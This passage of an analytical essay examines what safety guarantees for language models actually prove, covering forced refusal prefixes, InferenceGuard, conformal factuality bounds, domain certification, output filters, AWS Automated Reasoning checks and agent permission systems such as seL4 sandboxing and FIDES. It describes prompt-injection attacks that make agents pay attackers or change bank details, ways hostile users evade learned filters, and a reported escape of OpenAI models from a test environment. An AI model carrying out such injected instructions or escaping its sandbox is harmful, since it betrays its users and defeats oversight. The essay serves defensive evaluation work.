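2. A small classifier reads the result. After a harmful request, the model tends to explain that the request is illegal or unethical. After a harmless one, it tends to make up an excuse, for example that the user's list is incomplete.
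3. If the classifier detects a refusal on grounds of harm, the model finishes the refusal. Otherwise, the program discards the text and the model answers the original request without a prefix.

The final response is therefore no longer certain to begin with the safety prefix. If the classifier misses a harmful request, the model answers it as it would without the defence.

Zhao and colleagues tested five attacks on 50 harmful requests and report "near 0%" success rates for most of them. They call these "defense success rates" but evidently mean attack success rates. On the Vicuna model, four of the five attacks did have low success rates, between 2% and 4%, but the fifth succeeded 54% of the time. The average for another model, Guanaco, was not near zero but 16%.

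These rates also have a more serious problem, because the researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry". The defence itself put those words into Vicuna's and Guanaco's responses, so whenever the classifier kept the forced opening, the response counted as a refusal whatever the model wrote next.

Zhao and colleagues recognized that phrase matching might be inaccurate, so they also had GPT-4o mini score each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). For one attack on Guanaco, the success rate was only 12%, but the average harm score was 3.18. If the other 88% of responses had been harmless, the average could not have been higher than 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48. Many of the responses that counted as refusals must therefore have contained material that GPT-4o mini scored as harmful.

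Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) were more careful about a similar control in *Refusal Tokens*. They trained a model to begin every refusal with a special token, so that a developer can make refusals more or less common by changing how readily the model writes it. They point out that the link between the token and an actual refusal "is not guaranteed", and they measured refusal rates by having another language model judge the responses rather than by counting the tokens.

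### Why the first words matter so much

Safety training seems to work largely by changing how a response begins, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. When they gave the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat a set of harmful requests, 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their base versions assigned to each token of the same harmful answers, and found a much larger difference for the first few tokens than for later ones.

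They suggest two causes. People who write example responses for training refuse harmful requests at the start, and would find it unnatural to begin helping and then stop. In later training, the model receives rewards for responses it writes itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. More than a year later, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, still described the alignment of language models as "strong but shallow".

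*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) found that in small open models, an early stretch of the response steers the rest, mostly because a model bases every new token on the text so far.

Safety wording works less well at the end of the reasoning, when the model has already worked out an answer. Jeung and colleagues compared their sentence at the start of the reasoning with a similar one at the end, "Wait, lastly we need to think about safety". With the late version, the harm score on StrongREJECT was 30.4 points higher for R1-7B and 18.1 points higher for R1-8B.

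A safety prefix can also fail if it comes too early. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and Yang and colleagues trained a new list, called SafeToken, to act as a safety prefix that isn't a word. Placed at the start of the response, it reduced the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT to 4.8% for R1-7B and 2.2% for R1-8B. When they trained a token the same way for the start of the user's prompt, the rates were 64.9% and 41.9%, higher than with no token.

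To find the reason, they identified patterns of activations that go with refusing in related models with ordinary safety training. These patterns were partly present while the R1 models processed a harmful request, but weakened sharply at the first token of the response. The R1 models nearly always start with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refuse. Strengthening the refusal pattern at that one token, without forcing any words, reduced harmful answers to 15.02% on R1-7B and 7.35% on R1-8B. This is good evidence that the first token affects what follows. However, the pattern also weakened in R1-8B on harmless requests, so the drop does not reliably predict a harmful answer.

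Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that reasoning models that start badly rarely correct themselves later in the trace. They studied four newer open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would eventually refuse from the activations at the first token of the trace, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The first word itself was almost useless for predicting this.

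They then cut traces short and had the model write eight final answers from each one. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse. This measure is one when the answers split evenly and zero when they all agree. After the first 20% of the trace, the average disagreement was below 0.2 for every model, so most sets of answers were nearly unanimous.

A forced prefix could still be useful despite these results, because the classifier predicts what the model will do without intervention, and forcing new words changes the text that the model continues. If the outcome is nearly settled early in the trace, the beginning is also the sensible place to intervene.

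But when Ri and colleagues tested existing ways of intervening while the model writes, including SAFEPATH's, the methods either had little effect or reduced harmful answers while increasing over-refusal. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off on XSTest. We would expect both results if a safety sentence mostly makes the model more likely to refuse any request that sounds dangerous, without making it much better at recognizing which requests are dangerous.

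## What is proved when a paper claims a probabilistic safety guarantee?

The experiments with forced prefixes measured how often a model wrote something harmful. Some papers offer proofs that harmful responses are rare or never occur. A correct proof can still mislead readers, because it may be about a score rather than harm, or about an ideal program rather than the one the researchers tested.

### A safety budget for each response

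*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a search method called InferenceGuard. The paper was first released in 2025 and was later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

The paper treats writing a response as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices with costs and limits. The state is the text so far, and each choice is the next token. A policy is a rule for making these choices. Every response has a task cost, which is low if it is helpful, and a safety cost, which is high if it is harmful. The best policy has the lowest expected task cost among those that keep the total safety cost within a budget.

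The budget could apply to the average cost across responses or to the cost of every response. Suppose the budget is 10, and a policy's total safety cost is 0 in nine responses out of ten and 100 in the tenth. The policy would meet a limit on the average, which is 10, even though one response in ten is far over budget. Ji and colleagues require the total to stay within the budget "almost surely", which in mathematics means with probability one.

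To do this, they add the remaining budget to the state. Ignoring a small discount on later tokens, the program starts with a budget of 10 and subtracts each token's safety cost. After two tokens with costs of 4 and 3, it has 3 left, so a token with a cost of 5 would exceed the budget. A response that exceeds the budget receives a large penalty in place of its normal task cost.

### What the theorem assumes

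The theorem applies when exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty. If a policy solves the problem and its expected cost is finite, it stays within the budget with probability one. A policy that exceeded the budget even once in a billion responses would have an infinite expected cost, because one billionth of infinity is still infinite.

The result depends on three assumptions.

- Someone has supplied a function that gives the safety cost. The theorem does not show that its scores match what people would consider harmful.
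- Costs are never negative, so nothing can cancel out the infinite penalty.
- A policy exists that solves the problem exactly and has a finite expected cost.

The third assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, because with an infinite penalty, a policy can have a finite expected cost only if it never exceeds the budget. The theorem is still useful because it shows that adding the budget to the state turns the original problem into one with the right solution, but it does not show that any program finds that solution.

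A real program needs a finite penalty, which weakens the result even if the program solves the problem exactly. Let C be the expected cost of the best policy that never overspends, and let n be the penalty. The optimal policy costs no more than C, and overspending contributes at least n times its probability to that cost, so

P(overspending) ≤ C / n

If C is 5 and the penalty is 1,000, up to 0.5% of responses could be over budget. The probability of staying within the budget approaches one as the penalty grows.

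### What InferenceGuard does instead

InferenceGuard can't solve the problem exactly for a real language model because there are far too many possible responses, so it searches for good ones. In the 2025 version, the model writes 128 or 512 candidate passages of 32 tokens each. InferenceGuard scores them, keeps the best quarter and continues from those, up to 128 tokens in total.

An unfinished response may not have a safety cost yet, so Ji and colleagues trained a critic to predict from the model's activations whether the finished response will be within the budget and what its task cost will be. The critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters, learned from five sampled responses to each training request, and its predictions can be wrong.

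The search can also fail to find a safe candidate. If so, the program searches again, avoiding the tokens that failed candidates used. If the second search fails too, the program continues with the best candidates it has, so it can return a response that is over budget.

The costs also seem to violate the assumption about negative values. With InferenceGuard and the critic, responses from the model Beaver-7B-v3 had an average safety cost of −2.94. If the program subtracts negative costs from the budget without adjusting them, harmless text adds to the budget, and the extra could offset a harmful passage in the same response.

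### Safety rates of 91.04% and 100%

Ji and colleagues tested a model without safety training, Alpaca-7B, and one with it, Beaver-7B-v3, on requests from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. In the table, "best of 500" and "best of 200" are best-of-N with the same budget rule.

| Model | Method | Responses within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | No control | 29.47% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best of 500 | 65.74% | 145 |
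| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.14% | 65 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | No control | 75.89% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Best of 200 | 97.76% | 58 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard, no critic | 99.7% | 39 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 39 |

The improvement on Alpaca is large, though a user would have to wait more than a minute for each response. About 9% of responses still went over budget, so the program that Ji and colleagues tested does not have the property in the theorem.

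The 100% safety rate for Beaver means that a cost model, a network trained to score harmfulness, scored every response within the budget. The same cost model helped to train the critic and guide the search, so the result means that InferenceGuard always found a response that passed its own scoring model. Ji and colleagues did not report a safety rate from a separate judge.

A much simpler program could reach 100% on this measure with any model. It would score each finished response and replace any that was over budget with a fixed refusal. This would work as long as the cost model scored the refusal as within budget, but many users would get no answer. InferenceGuard's achievement is finding acceptable responses that also score well for helpfulness.

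In one version of their abstract, Ji and colleagues write that their approach "ensures LLMs generate safe responses almost surely". In another, they write that it "aims to" do so and that the formal guarantee is relative to "the given cost model". The second wording is much closer to what they proved. At most, their evidence shows that an exact solution would always satisfy the cost model, and that their approximate solution did so on 91.04% of test requests with one model and on all of them with another. They leave jailbreak attempts, and whether the guarantee would still hold under them, to future work.

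### When "safe" means "accepted by a judge"

Other methods also define safety by a model's labels. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes "certified" generation in which a program splits a response into separate claims and a guard model checks each one. The guard's labels for every claim must fall within a permitted set. Even this constraint holds strictly only at the safest end of a setting that trades safety against speed. At the fastest end, the method is ordinary greedy decoding.

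A small error rate in the judge can become a large one in the output. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of harmful responses and correctly accepts 90% of harmless ones, and the program keeps generating responses until the judge accepts one. If half of the model's responses to a request are harmful, about 5% of the accepted ones are harmful. Now suppose an attacker finds a wording that makes 99% of the model's responses harmful. Out of 10,000 responses, the judge accepts 495 harmful ones and 90 harmless ones, so about 85% of the responses that reach the user are harmful.

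Sampling more responses does not necessarily improve the result. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) discusses best-of-N with one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. As N grows, the chosen response approaches the best possible one if both scoring models are accurate and the original model can produce that response. If the scores contain errors, the choice may not improve, because a larger sample is also more likely to include a response with wrongly favorable scores.

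### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold, with a proof of how often that threshold will be adequate for a new case. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the method to false statements in GPT-4's answers.

1. GPT-4 answers a set of calibration questions, and a second prompt splits each answer into separate claims.
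2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The most successful scoring method generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim.
3. People label each claim as correct or incorrect.
4. For each answer, the program finds the safe threshold, the lowest cutoff from which no incorrect claim remains, however much further the cutoff rises. If an answer has a false claim with a score of 2 and its other claims are true, the safe threshold is just above 2.
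5. The program sorts the safe thresholds from all n answers and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed error rate.
6. In new answers, the program removes every claim that scores below this threshold.

With 500 calibration answers and an allowed error rate of 10%, the program uses the 451st smallest safe threshold, because 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which rounds up to 451.

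The proof assumes that the new answer and the 500 old ones are equally likely to appear in any order. The new answer's safe threshold is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. The chosen cutoff is high enough if that rank is 451 or lower, so the probability that it is high enough is 451/501, or just over 90%. The calculation doesn't require GPT-4 to be accurate or the confidence scores to be good.

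The theorem would hold even if the scores were random, but poor scores make the answers less useful. The program has to remove many true claims to get rid of the false ones. In the extreme case, it removes every claim and returns an empty answer, which counts as correct.

With the better scores, the share of GPT-4's biographies with no incorrect claims rose from about 30% to 80%, and the program removed about half of the claims. On math problems, the share rose from 75% to 95%. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves and counted subjective statements as correct. They point out that the guarantee works with any definition of correctness, including an automated fact checker's. If a company relies on a poor fact checker, the guarantee is still valid, but it covers only that checker's verdicts.

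A guarantee can also require the system to decline some requests. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a lower limit on the share it must decline. If a model is wrong on 30% of requests and the target error rate is 10%, any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution of the data must decline at least (0.3 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 22%, of requests.

Conformal risk control, a related method, limits the average of a loss that ranges from zero to one, rather than the rate of a yes-or-no error. *CARE* (2026) uses it to limit hallucinations (unsupported statements) in medical summaries, and another statistical procedure to limit omissions. Both limits matter to a doctor because a summary could avoid every unsupported statement by leaving out most of the patient's history.

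### Calibration data and real requests

Exchangeability is the assumption that every ordering of the 501 answers is equally likely. It holds if the calibration questions and the new question are independent draws from the same source. It can fail if a company calibrates on questions from doctors and then opens the system to patients, or calibrates on one version of a model and deploys another. It also fails for hostile users, whose requests are not random draws from the calibration source.

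In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, thresholds set on one dataset and used on another missed their target in 14 of 16 cases. An adaptive method that keeps adjusting the threshold also missed it in 14 of the 16 cases at every setting tested. These failures don't contradict the theorem, because its assumption no longer held.

The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration examples, whereas a company usually has only one set. Mohri and Hashimoto had 50 questions from each dataset and repeatedly split them in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits. With a larger calibration set of 500 independent examples, the true rate for that set would usually be within three points of 90%.

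### 90% on average

Even if the assumption holds, a guarantee of 90% accuracy on average allows much lower accuracy on some kinds of request. Suppose nine tenths of the questions are easy and the system answers 99% of them correctly, but it answers only 9% of the remaining, harder questions correctly. The average is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90, so the guarantee holds. Yet the system answers 91% of the hard questions wrongly, and these could be the ones where patients most need a reliable answer, such as questions about rare diseases.

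*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses questions about inventions and landmarks to demonstrate the problem. When calibrated on both categories together, the standard method and an adaptive one both reached the target on average, but only the adaptive one came close to it within each category.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that a finite sample can't provide an exact guarantee for every possible request without strong assumptions. A new request may have no close match in the calibration data, so the data alone can't show how the system will do on it. Developers can instead choose features of the requests, such as their topic, and aim for the target across those features, but this leaves out differences that the features don't capture.

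A developer can bound the probability that a model responds harmfully to a single known request by generating many responses to it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) examines such bounds, which need no assumption about other requests. Each bound applies only to the request and settings tested, so a developer would have to repeat the work for each new request. Sampling error also limits how low the bound can go.

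### Domain certification

A different kind of proof covers every possible prompt, including hostile ones. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a health chatbot that someone tries to use for help with tax fraud. Their method, VALID, uses two models. A capable general model, L, proposes a response y to the prompt x. A small guide model, G, trained only on medical text, then estimates how likely y is without seeing the prompt. The program accepts the response only if

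L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where N is the number of tokens in the response and k controls how strict the test is. If the response fails, the program tries again, up to T attempts, and then declines to answer.

In any one attempt, the program returns y with a probability of at most L(y | x), and never returns it if the inequality fails. Over T attempts, this gives

P(program returns y) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

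The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side of the bound. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes L much more likely to write about tax fraud, L(y | x) rises, G(y) stays the same, and the program rejects the response. The proof assumes nothing about L, because the bound follows from how the program is built.

For example, suppose an off-topic response has ten tokens and G gives each a probability of 0.01. With k = 2 and one attempt, the bound is 2^20 × 0.01^10, or about 1 in 10^14. If G gave each token 0.05, as it might for medical text, the bound would be about 1 in 10 million. That is still small, but any particular ten-token response is unlikely anyway.

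In the experiment with medical questions, the off-topic texts were answers to general-knowledge questions. For 99% of them, the bound was at least a million times lower than the probability that L gave the text with an ordinary prompt. The low bounds are therefore not just a result of long texts being unlikely.

However, each bound applies to one exact text, and there are countless ways to explain tax fraud. Bounding the chance of any off-topic response would require adding up the bounds for every such response, which Emde and colleagues call intractable. Instead, they report the highest bound among a finite set of off-topic texts.

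This difference affects one of the paper's examples, a system that handles ten requests per second, or about 315 million a year. The paper suggests a bound of about one in a billion if the operator can tolerate one response from the off-topic set each year. But the bound applies to each text separately. If the set contains 1,000 texts and each reaches the bound, the limit for the whole set is about one in a million, which would allow about 315 such responses a year.

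Tighter bounds also make the program reject more good answers. With a maximum probability of 1 in 100,000 for any text in the medical test set, the program wrongly rejected 15% of on-topic responses, and the system's score on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a maximum of 1 in 10 billion, the score fell to 47.7%.

The guarantee is relative to the guide model, G, so it is only as meaningful as G is accurate at separating on-topic text from off-topic text. G doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't measure whether a response fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year," which is a sensible answer to how often a tax report is due but terrible advice on how often to shower. They also warn that G may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a health chatbot could recommend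 a dangerous dose in ordinary medical language and pass the test.

To reduce the risk of reproducing copyrighted text, *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits how far a model's output probabilities can move from those of a reference model that the developers treat as safe. At each token, the program limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities. The paper proves that if the limits for the individual tokens add up to K, the whole response's divergence from the reference model is at most K.

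A limit on the average log ratio is weaker than VALID's limit on the ratio for each text. Suppose K is 10, using natural logarithms, and the reference model would write a forbidden text once in 10^20 responses. If the ratio for every text were at most e^10, the new system would write a forbidden text less than once in 10^15 responses. If only the average log ratio were limited to 10, it could write one in about 23% of responses.

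## What can checks outside the model guarantee?

A control can also act after the model has finished writing. A separate program checks the draft, and the system returns the draft only if it passes. Otherwise the user gets an error message, a fixed refusal or the result of another attempt.

The rule guarantees by construction that every returned text passed the check, C, even if C passes or fails drafts at random. An opponent who controls the model's probabilities may be able to make every draft fail, leaving the user with no output, but can't get a failing draft returned.

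The guarantee holds only if the program that runs the checker C returns exactly the text that C checked, and withholds the draft when C crashes or runs out of time. If the program translates the draft into Spanish after the check, the user receives text that C never examined. If a developer lets drafts through during an outage to keep the service running, the guarantee doesn't cover those drafts.

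The rule guarantees harmless output only if C never passes a harmful text. C can block any number of harmless drafts without weakening this guarantee, but users may give up on the service if it blocks too many.

### Exact and learned checks

An exact check tests a property that a program can settle by computation. The table gives four examples.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
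|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text is valid JSON | Whether the values are right |
| Type checker | The program obeys the language's type rules | Whether it does what the user wanted |
| Test run | The program gave the expected results on these tests | What it does with other inputs |
| Database lookup | The order number is in the database | Whether the order belongs to this customer |

A learned check, such as a guard model, estimates a property that has no exact definition, such as harmfulness, so it can accept text it should reject and reject text it should accept. According to *Position* (2026), a sound symbolic verifier certifies whatever it accepts, but "soundness becomes probabilistic" when the verifier is a learned judge.

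An exact check gives the same guarantee however good the model is, though a better model's drafts pass more often. *Position* cites a system that solved 95.08% of the problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of formally stated mathematics problems, with the proof language Lean checking its proofs. A worse model would solve fewer problems, but the proofs that Lean accepted would still be correct.

Developers often combine several checks. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that the strength of the combination depends on how reliable each check is, and that many of the checks are themselves learned. If a draft must pass both a JSON parser and a guard model, every returned text is valid JSON that the guard model accepted, but the parser doesn't correct the guard model's mistakes about harm.

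### A filter that catches 95% of harmful drafts

Suppose 2% of a model's drafts are harmful, and a learned filter blocks 95% of the harmful drafts and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 drafts, the results would be as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Blocked | 1,900 | 980 | 2,880 |
| Returned | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |

With the filter, about 1 in 970 returned texts is harmful, compared with 1 in 50 without it. A service that returned a million texts a day would still return about 1,000 harmful ones. About a third of the blocked drafts are harmless, because harmless drafts are much more common overall.

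The figure also depends on how often the model's drafts are harmful, so a developer who replaces the model has to recalculate it.

A second filter with the same catch rate would reduce the 100 harmful texts to 5 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's. Their mistakes are probably related, because the drafts that got past the first filter are likely to be harder to recognize. If the second filter caught only half of them, 50 would remain. With the same 1% error rate, it would also block about 970 more harmless drafts.

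Hostile users can lower the catch rate too, by looking for requests that make the model write harmful text the filter misses. Suppose that half of the drafts for these requests are harmful and the same filter as before catches only 20% of those. Out of 100 drafts, the system returns 40 harmful texts and about 50 harmless ones, so about 45% of the texts that pass the filter are harmful.

Hostile requests don't weaken a correct exact check in this way, though an attacker can easily find harmful text that passes a JSON parser.

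### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A company can try to avoid the errors of learned checks by having a program prove that each answer is right. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product for this, Automated Reasoning checks, as part of Bedrock, its platform for building applications on language models. The checks compare answers with a company's written rules, such as its parental leave policy.

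AWS has described its Automated Reasoning checks in very strong terms. It wrote in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) that such tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". In the launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), it promised "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations". The same sentence gives the 99% figure, which is odd because a proof would leave no errors.

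AWS's Automated Reasoning checks combine a proof with steps that can go wrong. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of AWS's current documentation, describes how they work.

1. The product turns the company's policy document into logical rules about a set of variables. One rule might be that if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, the employee is eligible for parental leave.
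2. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models each translate the question and answer into those variables. "I'm a full-time employee and I've been here for 18 months" becomes `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the chatbot's "Yes" becomes a claim that the employee is eligible.
3. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, tests whether the claim follows from the rules. Here it does, so the result is VALID.

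The third step is an exact check, which AWS calls mathematically sound. AWS says the second step may contain errors because it uses language models. The first step also uses language models, but people can review and correct the rules.

Suppose an employee writes that she works full days, but only on Mondays and Tuesdays, and the models set `isFullTime` to true. If she has worked there for 18 months, the solver will prove that she is eligible. The proof is correct for the logic the solver received, but the answer may be wrong.

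AWS gives each translation a confidence score, the share of models that produced an equivalent translation. A score of 1.0 means that all the models agreed, but they could all have made the same mistake about the part-time employee. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, rightly treats agreement between two formal versions of a statement only as evidence that the translation is faithful.

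The check can also miss parts of an answer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might be judged VALID if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. The product reports its findings but doesn't block anything, so the developer has to write the rule that returns only VALID answers.

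Researchers who check computer programs face the same translation problem. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow that translates a program into a formal language and has an exact verifier check proofs about the translation. The paper warns that this "should not be construed as end-to-end formal verification", partly because there is no complete formal proof that the translations are correct. It instead uses the term "formal program reasoning", which is more accurate than "provable assurance".

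### What the 99% measures

The launch post doesn't explain how AWS measured its 99%. The closest figure with a published method comes from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues at AWS. They report over 99% "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. This differs from the usual logical sense, in which a sound check never accepts anything wrong.

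They tested the product on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody had corrected the rules that the product extracted from the documents. The table compares the product with a language model that judged the answers directly.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | "Soundness" | Approvals that were right |
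|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| AWS, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Language-model judge, three votes must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |

In its default setting, which requires all three translations to agree, the product made 10 wrong approvals, and 10 out of 1,689 is about 0.6%. But a check that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100% by this measure. The product approved only 179 answers in total, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. This second figure matters more to a customer who has just received an approved answer.

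An and colleagues acknowledge that a check can score higher on their measure by withholding approval, and they report the other figures alongside it. They chose the measure because companies wanted to know how likely a given request was to get a wrong approval. That question is reasonable, but calling the measure "soundness" will mislead readers who know the word's usual meaning.

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS, 2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which many readers would take to mean that the product approves nearly all correct answers.

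With one translation, the product did about as well as the language-model judge, so the exact solver gave no clear advantage in this test. Requiring translations to agree removed most of the wrong approvals, but also almost half of the right ones.

The solver can still catch errors that a model misses. In one of the researchers' examples, a senior has $35.40 to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says this isn't enough. Two Claude models accepted the answer. The solver found that buying $15 of credit for $9 changes the discount and brings the total, with tax, to just under $35.34.

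The AWS product also approved fewer wrong answers after repeated revision. An and colleagues had a model revise its answers up to ten times, using each check's feedback. For 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer, the AWS product eventually approved one answer, the three-vote judge approved nine, and three other language-model checks approved all 14. Each revision gives the model another chance to produce a wrong answer that the check accepts, so developers should test a check with the revision loop running.

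Human review of the extracted rules may help a great deal. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of review reduced wrong approvals from two to zero and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. But the test had only 18 wrong answers, and the reviewers had used some of the test cases while correcting the rules.

### Restrictions on actions

Many language models now work as agents, meaning they can use tools to send emails, make payments or change files. The model requests an action by writing a tool call, which a separate program can either carry out or reject.

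An allow-list is a list of the tools an agent may use. If an office assistant's list contains only `read_email`, it cannot send a payment, whichever model it uses, as long as the program enforces the list and nothing can bypass it. Strict arguments, such as those Anthropic offers, also guarantee that tool names and inputs match their schemas, apart from the capitalization exception.

If the developer adds a `send_money` tool that takes a recipient and an amount, a strict call will contain both, even if it sends $5,000 to a fraudster. The developer could add an exact check that the recipient is on a list of suppliers and that the amount matches an unpaid invoice, but the agent could still pay a false invoice from a listed supplier.

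*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tests how well permissions can protect against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. It enforces the permissions with seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose code has machine-checked proofs of correctness for certain configurations. The proofs matter because permissions can fail if the program enforcing them has a bug. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the only program connecting it to the outside.

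Alhindi ran GPT-4o mini three times on each of 249 attack cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks and attackers plant instructions in the data. 48% of attacks succeeded when the agent could use every tool, compared with 7% when it had only the tools its task required. The agent attempted 2,095 calls to tools it didn't have, and the kernel refused them all.

The refusals hold for any model, but the 7% depends partly on GPT-4o mini, which didn't always carry out the attacks it could have. So Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed, much like the opponent who controls the model's probabilities. The script succeeded in 248 cases with every tool available. With restricted tools, 67 of those attacks (27%) still succeeded, and the kernel stopped the rest. The 27% is a better estimate than the 7% of how well the permissions themselves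 work on these cases.

Every attack that got through used only permitted tools. With GPT-4o mini, about half of them paid the attacker using `send_money`, which the agent needed for paying a bill. Alhindi also took each task's permissions from the benchmark's solution. A developer who has to choose permissions in advance would probably allow more. His prototype ran in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover.

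Several agents with sensible permissions can be unsafe together. Alhindi built a team of agents to pay a company's suppliers. Only one agent could read email, and a different agent could change suppliers' bank details. A malicious email asked for such a change. In 23 of 40 runs, the request was passed along to the agent that could change the details, and in seven runs that agent changed them. When Alhindi replaced the email agent with a parser that extracted only a few invoice fields, the request did not reach another agent in any of 40 runs.

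### Tracking where data came from

A permission can't distinguish a payment the user requested from one requested in a malicious email. Some systems therefore track the source of the data behind each tool call. One is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to Alhindi, a trusted model plans the work using only the user's request, and the program then tracks the source of every value. It can refuse a payment if the recipient's details came from an email.

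*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything the model writes after reading untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. Before each important tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy and stops the call if they break it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize her emails and send the summary to her manager. One email contains an instruction to forward her mail to an attacker. If the agent read the emails directly, the program would have to block the agent from sending anything afterwards, including the message to the manager. FIDES instead stores the emails in a variable that the main model can refer to but not read. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary, and the main model sends it without having seen the attacker's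 instruction.

FIDES guarantees that no important tool call goes ahead unless its labels satisfy the policy. On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. FIDES allowed 21 without its policy checks and none with them. The zero leaves out three attacks that the benchmark counted as successful. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases and excluded them because either the benchmark had misjudged them or the policy permitted what the agent did. The zero therefore means that no attack violated the policy, which the design guarantees if the program works correctly.

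The result also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. A company can't do this because it doesn't know where future attacks will appear, so it may mark a field as trusted when an attacker can change it.

The checks also stopped the agents from completing many legitimate tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

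| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks in every group of tasks except travel. Some of its failures were unavoidable under the policy. For example, many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes with the variables. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model instead of GPT-4o, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

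Costa and colleagues list several things that FIDES does not prevent. A malicious email can still make the second model write an empty or misleading summary. An attacker who can see which tools the agent uses, or how long it takes, may learn something about private data. The model can also make a bad decision with no attacker involved. In one task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because one payment was large, without reading what any of the payments were for. The policy allowed this because the agent had read only trusted data.

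Instead of blocking a call, the program can ask the user whether to allow it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of an email with ten tasks for the agent. The user could approve each action separately, or approve the email once and let the agent carry out all ten tasks. Approving the email is more convenient, but if it contains an attack that the user didn't notice, the program will treat the attacker's instructions as trusted.

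## How much can a measured safety rate support?

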